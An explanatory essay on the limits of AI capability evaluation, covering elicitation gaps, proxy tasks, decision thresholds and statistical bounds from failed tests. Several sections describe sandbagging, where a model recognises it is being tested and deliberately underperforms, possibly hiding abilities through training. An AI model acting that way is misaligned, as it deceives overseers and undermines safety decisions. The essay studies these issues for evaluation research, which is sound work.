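# Can evaluators reliably bound the capabilities of an AI model they do not fully understand?

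## What it means to bound a model's capabilities

Capability evaluation means testing an AI model to learn what it can do. Developers and government institutes apply it mainly to general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. They focus most on abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computer systems. Companies use the results to make decisions about safeguards and release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these frameworks set capability thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards or cannot be released.

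A developer that places a model below such a threshold claims that the model's ability does not exceed a certain level. Showing that a model can do something is much easier than showing that it cannot. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

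### Why developers have to discover what a model can do

A conventional program does what its programmers wrote, so they can list its functions before anyone runs it. Developers instead train a general-purpose model by feeding text, images or other data through a network of simple processing units. When the network's output misses the target, an algorithm slightly changes the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths, called "weights", hold what the model has learned. Nobody writes instructions for translating Portuguese or repairing code, and researchers cannot yet read a complete list of the model's abilities from its weights. Models sometimes develop abilities that no one predicted.

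Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, conclude that developers learn what a system can do only by testing it, and that even testing is not always conclusive. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called predicting a model's abilities before training it "a fun guessing game". Uncertainty remains after training because performance also depends on the conditions of use. The same weights can score very differently with another prompt, more computing time or a better scaffold (software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act over many steps). *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), adds that performance also depends on the user's expertise.

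It is therefore not obvious what it means to say that a model "can" do something. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". On this account, refusing a task does not count as being unable to do it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which prompting or adjustments to the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. Risk assessors cannot always disregard absent capabilities, because an attacker who has the model's weights can do the further training. For their purposes, a capability is anything a model can do under some feasible way of using or adapting it.

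### Why success and failure prove different things

Suppose a tester gives a model twelve months of household accounts with an addition error in one month, and asks which month it is in. The model names September and points to the faulty sum. The tester now has a *lower bound* on the model's ability, meaning a level the model has shown it can reach.

If the marking software instead records a failure, the model may be unable to do the job. But the tester may also have worded the question badly, or pasted in the columns so that they ran together. The model may have needed a calculator, a second attempt or more computing time. Or it may have found the error but written "Sept." where the software expected "September". For reasons like these, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation and makes no diagnosis until similar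 items show the same pattern.

An *upper bound* is a level of ability that a model is claimed not to exceed under stated conditions. It is harder to establish than a lower bound. Let *C* be the best score that any feasible method would produce, and *M* the best score from the methods testers actually tried. Since the tried methods are among the feasible ones, *M* ≤ *C*, apart from chance variation. Evaluators measure *M* but want to know *C*. *Elicitation* is the effort they put into raising *M* through prompts, tools, attempts, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and the *elicitation gap* is *C* − *M*. Evaluators cannot turn *M* into an upper bound from scores alone; they also need an argument about the methods they did not try. How strongly a failure suggests that the model lacks a capability depends on *test sensitivity*, the probability that an assessment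 reveals a capability if the model has it.

A single success can also mislead, since a model that picks a month at random is right one time in twelve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore reserves the word capability for tasks that a model solves with at least a set probability, which excludes "lucky guesses". A model guessing at random would get the month right on three fresh sets of accounts only once in 1,728 tries, so repeating the test largely rules out luck. A flawed test is a harder problem. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test "sound" if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and "complete" if every output that meets the goal passes. A test that accepts an answer copied from a note left in the file is unsound and inflates the lower bound, while a marking program that rejects "Sept." is incomplete and makes a capable model look incapable. Even a sound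 and complete test leaves the elicitation gap open. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, treats a capability claim without its elicitation conditions as a claim about one testing configuration.

### The four steps of an assessment

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, sets out four steps for establishing an upper bound: choose a measure of risk, construct a proxy task, elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate from that result to the original risk.

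The measure of risk may be a yes-or-no condition or a quantity, such as the number of successful break-ins in a month, but evaluators cannot bound it if it is vague. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, sets one threshold at meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objected that this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. Even a precise measure can leave out some dangers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators who claim a model is safe assume they have considered every relevant route to harm, including routes that only the model might find.

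Testers can seldom run the dangerous task itself, so they substitute a safe, measurable *proxy task*. OpenAI's biological evaluations, for example, include questions about troubleshooting laboratory processes. A proxy can give an upper bound only if succeeding at it is necessary for succeeding at the dangerous task. If a model could cause the harm another way, it can fail the proxy and still be dangerous. Proxies can also overstate the danger. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) multiplies a model's readiness to answer dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless ones, and notes that the result may be too high if the model is less accurate on the dangerous questions.

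Evaluators then try to elicit the model's best performance. OpenAI's policy is to use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available at the time, with fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. A team can do all of this and still underestimate the model. Redwood Research considers a model that testers train to imitate human demonstrations. If the model could do better with a strategy that no human would use, this training teaches it a weaker method, and the testers record a score below what it could achieve.

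Evaluators have to extrapolate from a proxy test to the real world. They cannot tell from a model's answers to laboratory questions alone how far a novice using it would get at the bench, where materials, equipment and practice also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and adds that these tests often seem to overstate usefulness. Weak elicitation can therefore make an assessment too low, while a proxy that is easier than the real task can make it too high. Evaluators have no reason to expect these errors to cancel unless they have estimated both.

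### How a bound comes out too low

For safety the more worrying error is a bound that is too low. It has three sources, which call for different remedies.

The simplest of these is weak elicitation. The evaluators tested for the right ability but failed to bring it out, and better prompts, tools or training would have narrowed the gap. Redwood Research also counts some less obvious causes as weak elicitation, such as a lingering aversion to harmful tasks in a model trained to help with everything. Such an aversion tends to show up on many tasks, so general helpfulness training will probably remove it.

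Deliberate underperformance on a test, or *sandbagging*, is harder to address. It usually requires *evaluation awareness*, meaning that the model recognises it is being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. General training might not remove sandbagging that is limited to a few strategically important tasks. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states that behavioural testing gives no upper bound on a model's capabilities unless the model cooperates, because a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. This result concerns what is possible and does not establish how often sandbagging happens. In 2025, Redwood Research did not think the models of that time could limit their sandbagging to selected tasks. The *Preparedness Framework* provides for either an elicitation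 method that overcomes sandbagging or a conservative upper estimate of what the model would score without it.

A model may also have capabilities that nobody tested, the *unknown unknowns*. More effort on the existing tests does not help, because they don't measure these capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after a system has been developed and deployed. OpenAI's earlier framework had a category called "unknown unknowns", which the company dropped in April 2025. AI Lab Watch welcomed the change, saying that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. A company can hardly set a threshold for a capability it has not named, but low scores in the three areas that OpenAI tracked from then on (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) are evidence only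 about those areas.

### A bound for whom, with what means, and until when

The value of *C* depends on which methods are feasible, and that differs between actors. CSIS describes this difference using ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the expertise, money, materials and access that the actor can use to reach it. A model may add the same rungs to every actor's ladder, but a novice may still be far below the gate, while a state programme that already had laboratories may need only those rungs to reach it.

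Access matters as much as resources. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify an upper bound on misuse if they have better means than the attackers. For example, evaluators could fine-tune the model and test a version without safety training, while the public reaches it only through a monitored service. Redwood Research reduces the question to a comparison of the two sides' labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the lone attackers they stand in for, but they do not outmatch everyone who might experiment with a model whose weights are public. If the concern is a model acting by itself, there is no human attacker to outmatch, and evaluators have to elicit performance close to the model's true limit. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to justify a claim that anyone had done so.

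Bounds also become outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it regarded any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. AI Lab Watch agreed that tests give lower bounds but replied that their purpose is to establish an upper bound. It proposed adding a *safety margin* to the measured score to account for what better elicitation would bring out, and criticized OpenAI's document for not mentioning one. The two positions are compatible, since the measured score *M* can be the lower bound and *M* plus the margin the claimed upper bound. The remaining disagreement is over how large the margin should be.

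OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company still applied it in September, when it placed its Astra model at the highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model has the relevant ability "with the right tools and access". Any statement of a lower or upper bound on a model's capabilities should include such a condition.

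A developer can keep a capability bound current by testing again. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short periods with fixed conditions, each with its own assessment. Retesting works only while the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond to what it finds. Because nobody can recall published weights, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that providers of open-weight models do their elicitation before release. It also recommends that all providers publish the result as a lower bound, along with the test conditions.

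A bound on next year's model needs further assumptions. Developers typically watch for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before a dangerous one. According to Barnett and Thiergart, nobody can yet show that the precursors must come first, or that they would come early enough for the next round of tests to catch them before the dangerous ability appears.

### What people can draw out and what deployment can bring out

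Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, which use much the same techniques. *Human-bounding* elicitation puts an upper bound on what a person could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do if inputs in deployment "unlock" behaviour that the test inputs did not. This can happen without an attacker. For example, an AI office assistant that performed modestly on short, artificial exercises might do something quite different after weeks of working with a company's real correspondence.

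In both human-bounding and generalization-bounding elicitation, evaluators replace an actor they cannot observe with a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous. In human-bounding elicitation, the stand-in is a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker. In generalization-bounding elicitation, it is a version of the model that represents a pessimistic estimate of how the original could behave in use. A red team may be stronger than any plausible attacker and still miss what the model would do outside the test.

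Evaluators often build the stand-in model by fine-tuning it on the dangerous skill itself. They must then show that the training tasks trigger the same underperformance as the test tasks, and that training removes the underperformance it triggers. If ten tasks are split evenly between training and testing, for example, a model could underperform on just one of the test tasks, and that behaviour would never appear in training. Underperformance that does appear in training will persist if human graders cannot tell a mediocre answer from the best the model could give, which becomes harder as models overtake their graders.

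## The argument for assuming more than testers find

Several writers on AI safety conclude from the limits of testing that developers should treat a model as more capable than its results indicate. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model may fail a test because the elicitation was weak.
2. Tests cover only some of the tasks that matter.
3. No theory of the model tells evaluators what else it can do.
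4. Other people will try harder later.
5. Underestimating a model costs more than overestimating it.

Developers should therefore act as if the model can do more than testers have measured.

### How well the premises hold up

The commentary *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Changing the testing team made ten times as much difference to the score as changing the model.

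Coverage is harder to judge, since nobody has a list of the tasks that testers left out. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system that consistently gave dangerous instructions when users wrote their requests in an unusual code. Nobody discovered this until after the release, though testers could easily have checked for it if they had thought of it.

An engineer who has tested a steel beam under a few loads can calculate how it will behave under many others, because the theory of steel also covers untested loads. Evaluators have no comparable theory for language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give such assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Evaluators therefore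 rely on assumptions, often unstated. *The limits of black box evaluations*, an essay on tests that examine only a model's inputs and outputs, points out that people with different assumptions will interpret the same result differently.

Outside testers also work under constraints that later users may not share. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they depend on companies for voluntary access to unreleased models and face short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* points out that after release, anyone with a better scaffold, more computing power or a different idea of the model's strengths can exceed the developer's result.

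Whether underestimating a capability is worse than overestimating it depends on the capability. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on evaluation policy, compares the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity with a delay of some years or decades in deploying safe AI. On that comparison, underestimation is obviously worse. This is less obvious for a capability that could cause limited, repairable damage, especially if it also has valuable uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

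Weak elicitation, narrow coverage, missing theory and later effort are reasons to think a model's limit may lie above its measured score, but none of them shows how far above. The fifth premise, that underestimating a model does more harm than overestimating it, is a reason to act cautiously but not evidence about the model. Similarly, valuable contents give a homeowner more reason to insure a house but don't make a fire more likely. Anyone who accepts all five premises still has to decide whether to change their estimate of the model, their response to that estimate, or both.

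### Barnett and Thiergart's case against upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the current approach of measuring capability from observed behaviour cannot establish upper bounds, however thorough the testing. In their view, testers have no principled way to tell when they have brought out the best a model can do.

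Their main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. In the original test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. A separate team then built a new scaffold, called Project Naptime, with which the same model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* discusses what appears to be the same episode. It says that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but that Meta was wrong to think its tests had ruled them out.

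A second difficulty is that models can learn skills from material in the prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Suppose a dangerous task needs five skills and a model has three. Evaluators cannot easily predict whether it would learn the other two during the task, for instance by reading a manual. A model that narrowly fails tests of all five might also learn enough this way to succeed. Testing the skills separately therefore cannot show the limit of what the model can do on the whole task, unless evaluators also know how much it can learn during the task.

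Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that a capability is missing. This is right if "on its own" means without knowledge of the test's sensitivity. If evaluators knew that their methods revealed a capability in 19 out of 20 models that had it, a failed test would be strong evidence. The remaining objection is that evaluators do not know such figures, a problem they might be able to reduce.

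#### Misuse and autonomous action

Barnett and Thiergart think misuse is easier to bound than autonomous action, because evaluators only have to outdo human attackers. Even so, in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations missed important routes to harm. Evaluators also lose their advantage over attackers if somebody steals the weights, and they cannot easily check whether they would outdo a hostile state, because states keep their abilities secret.

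Capable attackers may not always try to draw out a model's abilities. A state with its own experts has little reason to spend months doing so if the model is no better than those experts. Barnett and Thiergart expect this to change once a model exceeds human ability, or once it makes an attack much cheaper by automating it. A model that automates an attack can therefore be worth a large elicitation effort even if it is worse than a skilled person at every step.

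If the concern is a model acting by itself, evaluators have to draw out its abilities as well as the model could use them. Fine-tuning can bring out a skill that people know how to demonstrate, such as exploiting a known type of software flaw. It helps less with a type of flaw that nobody has discovered, because nobody can supply examples. Redwood Research suggests reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, as a partial remedy. Trainers then need a way to score attempts but do not have to demonstrate the solution. The method still fails if the model never tries the successful strategy during training, which is more likely when there are very many possible strategies.

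A developer worried about misuse can test a trained model and decide not to release it, but a model whose aims conflict with its developer's could cause harm before the final tests, during training or internal use. Barnett and Thiergart therefore consider forecasts more important for this second risk, and they think current forecasts are unreliable.

#### Capabilities nobody thought to test

Barnett and Thiergart treat unknown unknowns as a separate limit. AI systems learn from different material and in different ways than people do, so human experience is a poor guide to which capabilities to test. A language model that had also learned from genomic data, for example, might notice biological threats that human experts overlook.

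Barnett and Thiergart expect the list of capabilities to check to become harder to write. A system that could learn new skills by itself would have no fixed set of capabilities for evaluators to check. If AI systems took over most AI research, the people who design tests might no longer understand the work well enough to know what to look for. Barnett and Thiergart consider these possibilities plausible but give no cases in which they have happened. Even so, the point limits what any safety margin can achieve, because evaluators can add ten percentage points to a test score only if someone has written the test.

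Barnett and Thiergart still want developers to run evaluations. They think a developer must act no later than when a test comes back positive, but that a clean result does not guarantee safety. They propose "conservative red lines", which would commit a developer to halt development at a test result well short of the dangerous level, and they want outside auditors to have the same access to models as the developer. They concede that it may be unclear how conservative a red line must be, and that they have no adequate alternative to evaluation.

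### Strict guarantees and probabilistic bounds

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, uses the term "evals gap". *Frontier Lag* describes it as the observation that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed when testers provide them. A model's failure without these aids therefore doesn't set an upper bound on what it can do with them, though other kinds of upper bound may still be possible.

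A *strict guarantee* is a claim that a model cannot do a task, whatever elicitation methods anyone later invents. To make one, evaluators would need something close to a complete scientific understanding of the model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* gives a further reason why tests of behaviour cannot supply the guarantee. Someone who sees fine distinctions can always act as though they saw fewer, but nobody can respond to a difference they cannot see. For example, a strong chess player can lose on purpose to a beginner, who cannot choose to play like a master. An evaluator who tests exhaustively can expose a model that draws fewer distinctions than the evaluator does, but a model that draws more can hide the extra ones.

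A *probabilistic bound* is a claim, with a stated chance of error, that a model will probably not exceed a certain level when people with specified means try to bring out its abilities over a specified period. Suppose a team gets a score of 20% after spending $1,000 on eliciting a skill, 30% after spending $10,000, and 40% after spending $100,000. If each tenfold increase in spending keeps adding ten points, an attacker with $1 million would reach 50%. The team finds that 95% of its past forecasts of this kind were within eight points of the actual score. Its central estimate is therefore 50%, and its 95% upper bound is 58%.

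The figures in this example are invented, but evaluators could collect real ones. They would record a forecast, test the same model again with a much larger budget, and use the errors to set the width of the next range. Forecasts are less reliable when a new method changes the model's performance abruptly. A line fitted through attempts with the original CyberSecEval 2 setup would probably not have predicted the jump from 5% to 71%. If such jumps are common, a range that accounts for them will be very wide, and its upper end will often lie above the danger threshold. Developers would then have evidence that they should be more cautious, even without knowing the model's limit.

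A contributor to the online discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* proposes a rougher bound. Their best guess is that the elicitation gap has shrunk or held steady since the release of GPT-4, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning, which draws out a model's ability on the kinds of task it trains on. Models may do worse on messier tasks because their ability on those tasks has been elicited less. Evaluators could therefore assume that a model could do the messy tasks as well as it does the trained ones. If it solved 80% of well-specified programming problems and 30% of open-ended ones, they would assume it could solve 80% of both.

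This method is quick and usually errs on the side of caution, but its bound applies only at the computing budget the developer used in training, so an attacker who uses more computing power could exceed it. The method also fails if the model has held back on the trained tasks or is naturally better at the messy ones. Redwood Research suggests checking for deliberate underperformance by seeing whether the model falls below the trend set by earlier models. For many capabilities, however, the trend may be too irregular for a shortfall to be strong evidence of holding back.

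Barnett and Thiergart's case is strong against strict guarantees but weaker against probabilistic bounds. Their examples show that evaluators have sometimes been badly wrong, but rejecting probabilistic bounds would also require showing that evaluators cannot learn how often they are wrong and by how much.

### Three ways to assume more

Evaluators who accept that a model may be more capable than its score indicates could respond in three ways. They could inflate their estimate of its ability, keep the estimate accurate but base decisions on the upper end of its range, or presume that the model has a dangerous capability until someone rules it out.

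The case for inflating an estimate is easy to confuse with the case for correcting it. If past retests raised scores by ten points on average, a team that adds ten points to a new score is correcting a known error, and the result is its best estimate. If the team adds another ten points to be safe, it is reporting a higher score than it believes is accurate.

After this second addition, a manager who receives the figure may not know that it already contains a margin and may add another. The team can also no longer tell a bad forecast from deliberate caution, which makes it harder to learn from its mistakes. A higher estimate can even be less safe. For example, a bank that overestimates a model's ability to find flaws in its software may stop looking for them too early. Some tests already overstate real-world usefulness, and an extra allowance may make that error larger.

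Developers can avoid these problems by stating the margin separately. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which AI developers can sign, encourages this. According to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must quantify a safety margin that accounts for earlier gaps or limitations in model evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a related duty to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to likely attackers' abilities and the model's expected use. Better elicitation narrows the gap that the margin has to cover. Song and colleagues similarly argue that more precise measurement would reduce the need for large margins.

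### Deciding by the upper end

A developer with an accurate estimate must still decide how small a risk to act on. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model has a particular dangerous capability. Let *L*_over be the loss from treating an incapable model as capable, for example through delay and unnecessary safeguards, and *L*_under the loss from treating a capable model as incapable.

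If the developer treats the model as capable, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*_over. If it treats the model as incapable, its expected loss is *p* × *L*_under. Treating the model as capable is the better choice when

*p* > *L*_over / (*L*_over + *L*_under).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* addresses the same kind of problem for programs that sort items into classes when some mistakes are worse than others.

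If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If underestimation is 99 times as bad as overestimation, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The developer should then act as if the model has the capability, even while remaining 98% sure that it does not. The ratio also determines which upper bound to use. Using a 95% upper bound, as in the example of the attacker with $1 million, means acting on any probability above 5%, which makes sense if underestimation is 19 times as bad as overestimation. A ratio of 99 calls for a 99% upper bound.

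#### What a clean test result is worth

Test sensitivity determines how far a clean result should lower *p*. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, so the probability before testing (the *prior*) is 10%. Assume the test never flags a model that lacks the capability. With a sensitivity of 60%, the test catches 60 of the 100 capable models and misses 40. These 40 pass, as do the 900 models without the capability, so a model that passes still has a 40 in 940 (4.3%) chance of having the capability. This is above the 1% threshold, so the developer should keep treating the model as capable.

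With a sensitivity of 95%, the test misses only five capable models. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous falls to 5 in 905, or 0.55%, and the developer can treat it as incapable. The two cases divide at a sensitivity of about 91%. In general, if π is the prior and *R* is the ratio *L*_under/*L*_over, a clean result is enough when the sensitivity exceeds

1 − (1 − π) / (π × *R*).

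The requirement changes considerably with the inputs:

| Prior probability of the capability | Sensitivity needed if underestimation costs 99 times as much | Sensitivity needed if it costs 999 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.8% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

These numbers are illustrative, and evaluators would find all three inputs hard to estimate. They can base the prior on earlier models and on the model's performance at related skills, but two careful teams' estimates could still differ by a factor of ten. At a cost ratio of 99, a team with a prior of 0.5% can treat the model as incapable without running the test, while a team with a prior of 5% needs a test with a sensitivity above 80% to reach the same conclusion.

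To estimate sensitivity directly, evaluators need models they already know have the capability, such as models in which researchers have hidden one. A test that works on these may do worse on an ability that arose in ordinary training. Adding more tests helps less when they tend to miss the same models. Five independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 60%, would together miss a capable model only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). But if all five use the same poor scaffold, their misses will tend to overlap, and their combined sensitivity may be little better than 60%.

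Sandbagging also limits an assessment's sensitivity. If evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a capable model would successfully hide the ability, sensitivity cannot exceed 80%, however good the test is otherwise. To reach 91% in the worked example, they must argue that the chance of successful hiding is below 9%.

For a capability that nobody thought to test, the sensitivity may be close to zero, and clean results on other tests barely change the probability that the model has it. METR (2025) includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in its outline of a safety framework based partly on the EU code. Such testing can reveal some of these capabilities, but evaluators would still find it very hard to estimate what share it had found.

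The people who bear the losses are often not the people who decide whether to release the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentives to prevent them. Suppose a company would bear only a tenth of the harm from underestimation but all the losses from unnecessary caution. Its ratio of losses would be 9.9 instead of 99, and its threshold would rise from 1% to about 9%. After a clean result from the test with 60% sensitivity, the probability that the model has the dangerous capability would be 4.3%. The company would rationally treat the model as safe, while a regulator that counted everyone's losses would not, even if they agreed completely about the model's abilities.

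### Presuming capability until someone rules it out

*Shifting the burden of proof* criticises the practice of assuming that a model is safe if evaluators find no danger. It argues that developers should have to prove their models are safe, and that a government or government-approved body should review the evidence. The paper uses drug regulation as its example. The US Food and Drug Administration requires a company to do extensive research, report a drug's risks and wait for approval, rather than relying on auditors to discover that the drug is dangerous. The paper also argues that developers are best placed to produce the evidence because they are likely to have more money, expertise and access than independent auditors.

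The proposal depends on what counts as proof. If developers had to give a strict guarantee, they could never release any model, since nobody can give one. The decision rule leads to the same result if *L*_under is infinite, as some might claim for human extinction. The threshold then falls to zero, and the smallest doubt about any model blocks it. The essay's author suggested full or nearly full understanding of a model's decision-making as one possible criterion, but admitted that there were no concrete answers yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that researchers still often could not trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

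*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) offers a more usable starting point, the *inability argument*, which claims that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were sufficiently motivated and nothing else stood in its way. For manipulation, a developer would give the model an incentive to manipulate people, place it in situations close to its intended use, measure its success with human participants, and compare the results with those of human manipulators. This replaces a vague demand for safety with a claim about a specific action under stated conditions. A regulator would still have to specify how much elicitation is enough and how much remaining probability of error it will accept.

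Once the regulator has done so, the presumption becomes much more like the decision rule. In the worked example, the prior of 10% is above the 1% threshold, so the developer should treat an untested model as capable until it passes a sufficiently sensitive test. For a small program that corrects spelling, the prior probability of a dangerous biological capability may be far below 1%, in which case presuming it would be wasteful. Placing the burden on developers still matters in practice, because they then have to pay for the evidence and cannot benefit from leaving a test undone.

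A developer can treat a model as capable and still release it with limits on access. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls such limits "a rational hedge" when a provider cannot tell what others will get its model to do. A developer usually loses less by restricting a harmless model than by never releasing it. If restrictions would prevent most of the harm, the developer should adopt them at a lower probability of danger than would justify withholding the model.

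## Mathematical results on what testing can show

Before a developer lifts such restrictions, it needs evidence that the model rarely or never succeeds at the dangerous task. That evidence is often a series of failed attempts, and statisticians have a simple rule for how much those failures can show.

### What a run of failures rules out

If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. A model with success rate *p* fails *n* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

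A model that fails all 300 attempts could therefore still have a success rate of 1%. The rule means that a model with a rate above 1% would fail all 300 less than one time in twenty, not that a rate of 1% is probable.

Drug researchers apply the 3/*n* rule to side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends also asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. Doctors who never take blood samples can miss liver damage, however many patients they enrol. Similarly, the 3/*n* limit in a capability test holds only for the methods the testers used, so it does not bound the elicitation gap.

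An attacker who can try repeatedly may succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. After 300 attempts it is 95%. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 1%, the rate per attempt has to be about 0.01% or less, and testers would need roughly 30,000 straight failures to show this. This calculation applies best when a failed attempt does the attacker little harm and the attacker can recognise a success. It applies less well when one failed break-in alerts the defenders and ends the campaign.

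Many dangerous tasks have several steps, and a model may almost never complete all of them in one test. Testers therefore sometimes start the model from prepared points along the way and test each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what it implies when the model fails every one of these tests. In one example, a model fails ten times at each of four steps. At 97.5% confidence, this record is still compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at every step.

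The record's implications for real use depend on whether the model loses its progress when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress, any four successes will do, and the same forty failures support the 1% claim for only 10 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the model is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than from the prepared starting point, which, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out, the tests do not check.

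### How far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind

An upper limit tells evaluators which success rates are consistent with a clean result. They also want to know how much the result should change their beliefs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a measure of this for tests in which red teams try to get harmful output from a model.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the unsafe hypothesis, a prompt produces harmful output with probability *p*ᵤ. Under the acceptable hypothesis the probability is lower, *p*ₛ = *r* × *p*ᵤ, where *r* might be 0.5. An unsafe model gets through *n* independent prompts without a harmful output with probability (1 − *p*ᵤ)ⁿ, and an acceptable one with probability (1 − *p*ₛ)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio* of a clean result:

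Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

Evaluators multiply their earlier odds that the model is unsafe by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, and a ratio of 0.1 makes them ten times smaller. To find how many prompts bring the ratio down to a target τ, set Λ ≤ τ, take logarithms and solve for *n*:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / [*p*ᵤ(1 − *r*)]

The approximation holds for low rates. It shows that a harm ten times rarer needs about ten times as many prompts.

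If a model that fails on 1% of prompts counts as unsafe and one that fails on 0.5% counts as acceptable, 458 prompts without a failure reduce the odds that the model is unsafe tenfold. Evaluators who started out 50% confident that it was unsafe would end at 9%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 prompts without a failure multiply the odds by only 0.77, which lowers the same 50% to 44%. Kaur chose 520 because AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has that many.

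| Unsafe rate | Prompts for a 95% upper limit at that rate | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold | Prompts to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The last two columns, like the examples above, take the acceptable rate to be half the unsafe one. After 299 clean prompts, a rate of 1% lies outside the 95% limit, but the odds have fallen only by a factor of about 4.5, because a model with a rate of 0.5% would pass that test only 22% of the time. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the unsafe rate, 255 clean prompts would cut the odds tenfold. A developer who cites such a result should therefore state both rates.

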